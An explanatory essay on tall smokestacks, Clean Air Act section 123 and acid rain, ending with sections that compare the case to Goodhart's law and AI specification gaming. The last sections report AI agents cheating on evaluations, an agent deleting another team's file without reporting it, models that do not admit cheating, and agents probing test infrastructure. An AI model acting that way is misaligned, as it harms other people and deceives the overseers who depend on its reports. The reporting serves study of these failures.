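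The plant described earlier emits 2,000 grams of sulfur dioxide a second and must keep the peak concentration below 1,300 micrograms per cubic metre. If its stack is 200 metres high, and its boiler house is 60 metres high and wider than it is tall, the credited height is 60 + 1.5 × 60, or 150 metres. Ignoring plume rise, the modelled peak from 150 metres is about 2,080 micrograms, so the plant must cut its emissions by about 38%. Without section 123, the state would have modelled the full 200 metres and required no cut.

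| Actual stack height | Permitted emissions if all height counts | Permitted emissions under section 123 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 555 g/s | 555 g/s |
| 150 m | 1,250 g/s | 1,250 g/s |
| 200 m | 2,220 g/s | 1,250 g/s |

A real plume would rise well above the stack, making the required cut smaller and perhaps unnecessary. The table also shows that section 123 removed the benefit of extra height only above 150 metres. An owner with a 100-metre stack could still more than double the plant's permitted emissions by raising the stack to that height.

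### Ten years of argument over height

Congress gave EPA six months to write the regulations. EPA proposed a version in January 1979 and issued the final one in February 1982, under a court-imposed timetable. Environmental groups sued, and in 1983 the D.C. Circuit upheld many of the provisions, struck down some and sent others back. EPA issued new rules in June 1985. Environmentalists, backed by northeastern states, and industry, backed by midwestern states, both challenged them. In 1988, more than ten years after Congress acted, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Thomas* that the new rules still did not fully comply with section 123, though it left most of them in place.

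Much of the argument was about the word "excessive." EPA had found that downwash raised concentrations on the ground by about 40% when a stack was 2.5 times the height of the building, so it called any larger increase excessive. But a 40% increase in a very low concentration may harm nobody, and in 1983 the judges told EPA to base its test on health and welfare.

If "excessive" means a fixed concentration, the stack height needed to avoid it depends on how much the plant emits. A regulator who assumes high emissions will find that the plant needs a tall stack, and crediting that stack then allows high emissions. NRDC wanted EPA to avoid this circularity by assuming that each plant had already used every available control, but the judges in *Thomas* held that section 123 did not generally require this. For stacks above the formula height, EPA's 1985 rules did assume low emissions, normally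 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units, the limit that applied to new plants in the 1970s. But when EPA tested the formula itself, the cleanest plant in its studies emitted 4.65 pounds, almost four times as much.

Judge Williams, who wrote the *Thomas* opinion, thought the system had "a certain eccentricity." People objected to tall stacks mainly because of harm outside the region, but the law responded by ignoring "conduct which indisputably helps clean local air." Nobody had tied the limits on dispersion to the damage it caused or to any target for total sulfur emissions.

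In the example above, the plant's actual peak after its 38% cut would be only about 730 micrograms, because the smoke still leaves from 200 metres. This would make the local air far cleaner than the standard requires. The cut would also reduce acid rain, but the size of the cut depends on the boiler house and the local limit, not on anything downwind. If the same plant had an 80-metre boiler house, it would get credit for all 200 metres and need no cut, so it would send as much sulfur to the same lakes as before.

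Section 123 was practical because states could apply it with local models and simple measurements. A limit based on downwind damage would have required them to trace sulfur across hundreds of kilometres, which scientists in 1977 could not do well. Congress could have avoided that problem by limiting total emissions, as it did in 1990.

### The stacks GAO counted

About 80 of the tall stacks in GAO's 2011 report, or 28%, entered service in the 1980s, but many of them may have been no taller than the height section 123 credited. People in the industry told GAO that a typical boiler house was about 200 feet high, which earns credit for a 500-foot stack. Utilities had also probably planned some of the 80 before 1977. The stacks from the 1980s therefore don't necessarily show that section 123 failed.

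GAO could compare the actual and credited heights of 48 tall stacks built since 1988. Seventeen were taller than their credited height, 19 matched it and 12 were shorter. Several of the 17 exceeded it by 2% or less, but the stack at Georgia's Hammond plant was 675 feet tall, with a credited height of 464 feet. Fifteen of the 17 replaced older stacks when plants installed pollution controls, and every boiler connected to the 17 had a scrubber. States could not supply the credited height for another 25 stacks, in some cases because the old exemption covered them.

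Utilities had ordinary reasons for the extra height. Some wanted the smoke to clear valley walls or to avoid downwash from cooling towers, which the simple formula leaves out. Others kept a height they knew worked. Scrubbers make the exhaust cooler and wetter, and one stack builder explained that owners did not want this moisture to corrode the neighboring old stack or cover it with icicles that could fall on workers. In 2006, TVA replaced the original 800-foot stack on Paradise's third unit with a 600-foot one, which was still 43% above its credited height.

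More than half (56%) of the boilers connected to tall stacks had no scrubber. These boilers were often smaller, making up 42% of the generating capacity served by tall stacks, and about 85% of them had entered service before 1980. Section 123 had evidently not forced most of these older plants to remove sulfur from their exhaust. Some were exempt, and others could meet their limits by burning low-sulfur coal or by counting the stack height the law still allowed.

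GAO found that generating capacity fitted with scrubbers grew from about 87,000 megawatts in 1997 to 140,000 in 2008. Officials and utilities attributed the increase to air rules such as the Acid Rain Program of 1990 and an interstate rule of 2005, both of which limited total sulfur dioxide emissions.

### Limits on the total

The Acid Rain Program aimed to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level by 2000. That reduction is about 12 times what Inco's Superstack released in 1980. The government issued a limited number of allowances, and a power plant had to hold one for each ton it emitted. Plants that made large cuts could sell their spare allowances to plants that found cuts more expensive. Building a taller stack did not reduce the number of allowances a plant needed.

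The cap limited the total amount of sulfur emitted but did not control where it fell. Each ton counted the same wherever it was released, so a plant upwind of vulnerable lakes could buy allowances and emit more, as long as it still met its local limits.

This mattered less over time because emissions fell so far. EPA's *50th Anniversary of the Clean Air Act* reports that power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions dropped 94% between 1990 and 2019. Sulfate falling in rain and snow decreased 86% between 2000–02 and 2016–18. The cap caused only part of the decline, since later rules, cheap natural gas and coal plant closures also reduced emissions. But the cap and the later interstate rules limited the tons emitted directly, while section 123 affected them only through a calculation about local air.

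Congress had also given downwind states some protection in 1977. The "good neighbor" provision now requires each state to prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to violations of ambient standards in other states. A downwind state can also petition EPA to limit particular sources in another state. Both remedies depend on ambient standards, so a state whose air meets them generally has no claim over acid falling on its lakes.

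EPA used the good neighbor provision to justify the Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005, which covered 28 states and was meant to cut sulfur dioxide by 3.8 million tons a year by 2015. EPA wrote the rule to reduce fine particles and ozone, which harm people's lungs, but cutting sulfur dioxide also reduces acid rain. A court found serious flaws in the rule in 2008 but left it in force while EPA wrote its replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule.

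The interstate dispute in 2026 is about ozone. EPA's 2023 Good Neighbor Plan limited nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, in 23 states. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Air Transport Rules*, the Supreme Court suspended the plan in June 2024 and EPA announced its rollback in March 2025. In January 2026, EPA proposed approving eight states' own plans instead (*Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS*). It planned to deal with the remaining states later that year (*Proposed Approval of State Plans to Address Cross-State Transport*). Ending the Good Neighbor Plan would weaken protection against ozone from other states but would not lift any limit on sulfur.

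### A standard for ecosystems

The 1970 act allowed EPA to set "secondary" standards to protect crops, wildlife, soil and water. EPA's original secondary standards included an annual limit on sulfur dioxide, but smelting companies challenged it, and a court sent it back to the agency in 1972. Hays (1978) writes in *Clean Air* that the limit "never reemerged." This left the three-hour limit of 0.5 parts per million, which did little to control the sulfur that plants steadily sent downwind.

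In December 2024, after more than 11 years of review, EPA's *Review of the Secondary National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024) replaced the three-hour sulfur dioxide limit with an annual limit of 10 parts per billion, averaged over three years. Guillén (2026), in *Trump admin wins defense of Biden-era EPA air rule*, describes this as a reduction from 500 parts per billion to 10. That comparison makes the change sound larger than it was, because a three-hour limit has to allow for brief peaks that an annual average smooths out.

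The new standard was not expected to lower sulfur dioxide levels, because EPA (2024) found that places meeting its existing health standard of 75 parts per billion over one hour would need no further cuts. National emissions had already fallen 89% since 2003. The new standard also still limits the gas in the air rather than the acid that reaches a lake.

The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued because EPA had not consulted the federal wildlife agencies about endangered species. The Trump administration defended the standard, which the previous administration had issued. On August 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) and left the standard in force. The judges held that EPA had no duty to consult because it had reasonably concluded that the rule would not affect protected species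 or their habitat.

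## Is this a case of Goodhart's law, and what can it show about AI?

American lawmakers spent about twenty years repairing rules that judged power plants by the air around them. People who study incentives would probably call this an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, quotes Strathern's better-known paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect more strictly, as occurring when optimization destroys the statistical link between a goal and its proxy.

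AI researchers also use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI agent that was meant to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead. Writers on AI do not appear to have used the smokestack case, so the comparison has to rely on definitions they wrote with other examples in mind.

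### What the measure stopped tracking

In the smokestack case, the proxy is the concentration of sulfur dioxide near the ground around a plant. The optimizer is the utility, which looks for the cheapest way to keep that concentration under the limit. The goal is harder to name. If it is clean air for the neighbours, the proxy is nearly the same as the goal, and tall stacks served it well. If it also includes protecting forests and lakes hundreds of kilometres away, the proxy works only as long as cleaner local air means lower emissions.

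The plume formula shows when that holds. The peak concentration is proportional to Q/H², where Q is the emission rate and H the effective stack height. With H fixed, a plant can lower the local peak only by emitting less. Once the owner can raise H, the peak can fall without any cut in emissions, and even while they rise. In the conditions assumed earlier, a plant that emits 1,000 grams a second from 100 metres produces a peak of about 2,350 micrograms per cubic metre. A plant that emits twice as much from 200 metres produces about half that peak, 1,170 micrograms.

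The air around the second plant is cleaner, and the monitors there measure it correctly. The case therefore differs from one in which a student copies homework and the grade no longer reflects what the student knows. But the monitor readings no longer provide much information about total emissions or distant harm.

Whether tall stacks made things worse overall depends on what plants would have done otherwise. Tall stacks may well have been better than short ones with the same emissions, since most of the sulfur would have left the district anyway. But if stack heights had been fixed, plants would have had to cut emissions to meet the same limit, and tall stacks look much worse by that comparison.

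### Which kind of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Tall smokestacks best match a type of adversarial effect they call the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. In this effect, a regulator gives someone an incentive to improve a metric, and that person does so by changing a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or had treated as constant. Here, that cause is stack height. "Adversarial" implies only that the two parties have different goals, so the term can apply to utilities that hid nothing.

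The cobra effect is a loose match in one respect, because Georgia's officials wrote stack height into their formula and so had neither overlooked it nor treated it as constant. The match is better if Congress is the regulator and the state and its utilities together are the party responding to the incentive. Even then, Congress could have noticed by 1970 that stacks were getting taller.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Tall stacks work similarly, because raising a stack changes the metric without changing emissions, but utilities rather than the regulator built them. Georgia's rule blurs this distinction somewhat, since the state invited utilities to build tall stacks.

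Extremal effects appear when someone pushes a proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The smokestack case shows a little of this, since a plume that rises above a stable layer of air can lose nearly all contact with the ground below. But the link between local readings and emissions fails well short of any extreme, because raising the effective height from 100 to 141 metres is enough to halve the peak concentration at ground level.

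The regressional variant of Goodhart's law comes from noise. If a regulator picks the plants with the best readings, some will merely have had favourable winds. Manheim and Garrabrant think no imperfect measure can avoid this effect, so it was surely present, but it doesn't explain why plants built 1,000-foot stacks.

### Objectives that leave something out

A mathematical result from AI research seems at first to predict what happened. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. A machine's objective includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the machine can gain more of one attribute only by giving up some of another.

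"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the machine optimizes fully and settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by trading a little of it for a little more of something in the objective, so it would not have finished optimizing.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing the incomplete objective eventually pushes the person below any level of utility, however low. The first is that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The second is that nobody can keep moving the world in any one direction without eventually running out of resources or falling below any given level of utility.

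The proviso about how far an attribute can fall matters a lot, as Neth shows with a small example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. There are two goods, x and y. Their total value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and resources restrict them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A machine that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if both goods started at 3, for a total of 6, but a slight gain if both started at 2, for a total of 4. If x stands for the air near a plant and y for distant lakes, a region where both were already in poor condition could be better off overall even after losing the lakes.

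Some of the theorems' assumptions hold for the smokestacks. The ambient standards left out something people valued, and money spent on scrubbers could not be spent on other things. The standards also stayed much the same for years, although courts and Congress changed what plants could do to meet them.

Other assumptions of the model don't hold here either. The machine in the model pursues its objective without limit, while a utility had no reason to make the local air any cleaner than the law required. The damage was also limited, because a lake can lose only the fish it has and a plant can emit only the sulfur in its coal. And the machine sacrifices attributes left out of its objective directly for ones included in it, whereas utilities in the 1970s mainly sacrificed lakes to save money. So the theorems don't show that tall stacks had to end badly, though they do explain why a utility judged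 only on local air had no reason to spare the lakes.

Simulations also suggest that harm is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on imperfect rewards in small artificial environments and gradually increased the optimization pressure. They found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Because they generated the environments and rewards at random, the figure can't be applied to real institutions.

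One remedy Manheim lists is to use a metric as a standard to meet rather than a quantity to maximize, because this can relieve the pressure on it. The ambient standards already worked this way, but they gave lakes little protection because plants could meet them most cheaply without cutting emissions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective as the machine acts. Their guarantee requires the machine to change the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. American utilities built tall stacks faster than the government revised its rules. Neth adds that choosing a better objective may require measuring the things the old one left out because they were hard to measure. Sulfur carried over long distances was hard to measure in the 1970s.

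### Was it just an externality?

An economist might explain this more simply as an externality, a harm that falls on outsiders. A plant in one state burned cheap coal, and people in another state, who had no say, got the acid. This explanation doesn't require any measure to have stopped tracking what it was meant to track.

Regulators had also approved what the plants did. Georgia's written rule offered a taller stack as a remedy, and EPA accepted the rule for almost a year before changing its mind. If the intended outcome was clean air nearby, the plants achieved it and were not gaming the rules under Krakovna and colleagues' definition. The researchers concede that harmful loopholes and welcome new solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. American Electric Power would presumably have considered its stacks a welcome solution.

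The best reply is in the 1970 act itself, which required EPA to set secondary standards that would protect "the public welfare from any known or anticipated adverse effects." A footnote in the Fifth Circuit opinion on Georgia's plan quotes the act's definition of those effects, which covers soils, water, crops, vegetation, animals and wildlife, among other things. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *§ 7602. Definitions*, Congress added soils and water in the same act, as part of a longer list that replaced references to injury to crops and livestock. The definition sets no limit on distance, so protecting a lake several states away from the plant was part of the law's goal.

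One objection to this reply is that Congress did not add until 1990 that effects count "whether caused by transformation, conversion, or combination with other air pollutants." Acid rain is such an effect, so a utility's lawyer in 1975 could have argued that the definition covered damage from sulfur dioxide but not from the acid it turned into. That argument would have been weak, because the older definition already described its list as incomplete. The 1990 wording probably clarified the meaning without changing it.

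Each reading seems right about different people. State officials and utilities knew that plants were meeting local standards through stack height, and that the harm passed to outsiders, which is an ordinary externality. Congress, however, had asked for soils and water to be protected, and EPA tried to do this by limiting gas near the ground, so at the federal level a proxy did fail. The judges in the Georgia case saw the problem in 1974, when they wrote that the pollutants "must end up somewhere."

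The judges also anticipated gaming of their own ruling. If the act required only that every state plan contain some emission limit, a state could set one too high to constrain any plant and rely on tall stacks as before. The judges therefore told courts to check how much each plan depended on cutting emissions. Manheim calls this kind of anticipation "pre-gaming" and recommends it to anyone who designs a metric.

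Sudbury has to be judged separately because the American statute did not apply there. Ontario had set Inco a target for total emissions in 1970, so the province had not confused total emissions with local air quality. It later gave up the target because it lost, or conceded, a negotiation.

### Gaming that benefits customers

Some people gain when a firm games a measure, which can make the gaming harder to stop. In *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) compared European cars' official fuel-consumption ratings, which came from a laboratory test, with the fuel use of more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands over twelve years. The gap between rated and actual fuel use was small and fairly stable before the European Union began to regulate cars' carbon emissions. For 2014 models it exceeded 50%, and about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy was false.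 Press accounts described carmakers fitting special tyres, removing mirrors and taping over seams for the test.

Buyers got cars that used more fuel than their labels indicated, but they avoided the higher prices that honest compliance would have brought. In Reynaert and Sallee's model of a rule requiring 5% better fuel economy, gaming left buyers about €200 per car better off than honest compliance. The later version of their study, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), found a net benefit to buyers over a wide range of assumptions. These figures exclude the climate damage from the extra carbon.

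Something similar probably happened with tall stacks. Utilities that put off buying scrubbers had lower costs to pass on to their customers, and people near the plant got cleaner air, so neither group had much reason to object. Reynaert and Sallee argue that customers normally help keep firms honest, but not when they share the savings. Unlike the false car ratings, though, the readings near the stacks were true.

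### Tall stacks and AI agents

AI agents now game their tasks often enough for testers to publish rankings. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, includes how often agents using each of 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

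That agent acted much like the utilities. It did free up space, just as tall stacks did keep the nearby air clean, but the harm fell on people the measure didn't cover. A tester who checked only free space would have recorded a success.

The smokestacks also illustrate a kind of harm that even a perfect search for cheating would miss. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking tests in which models hunt for a hidden string of characters within set rules. An automated monitor reviewed what they did, and every model attempted to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or the rules forbid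 it. By that definition, a Georgia utility that built a taller stack in 1972 did not cheat, because the state's own plan allowed it.

The history can't show how often AI systems will game their objectives, or whether more capable ones will do it more. We can't estimate a rate from one case chosen because it ended badly, in acid rain. We also can't infer what goes on inside a model from the motives of utility managers, who understood the law and calculated their costs. In its tests, AISI found no clear trend in gaming as capability increased, and thought the details of a model's training mattered a good deal.

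Tall stacks were also far easier to oversee than cheating by AI models, because a 1,000-foot chimney is plainly visible. American Electric Power advertised its position, and critics such as Elie Martel and the groups that challenged Georgia's plan objected early. By contrast, the models that AISI tested did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

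Congress could amend the law once the problem was clear, though it did not cap total emissions until 1990. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent may be a stricter instruction. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that telling models not to cheat on hacking tasks made cheating much rarer but did not end it. Some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure. Section 123 also only partly fixed the problem, because owners of short stacks still benefited from building up to the credited height.
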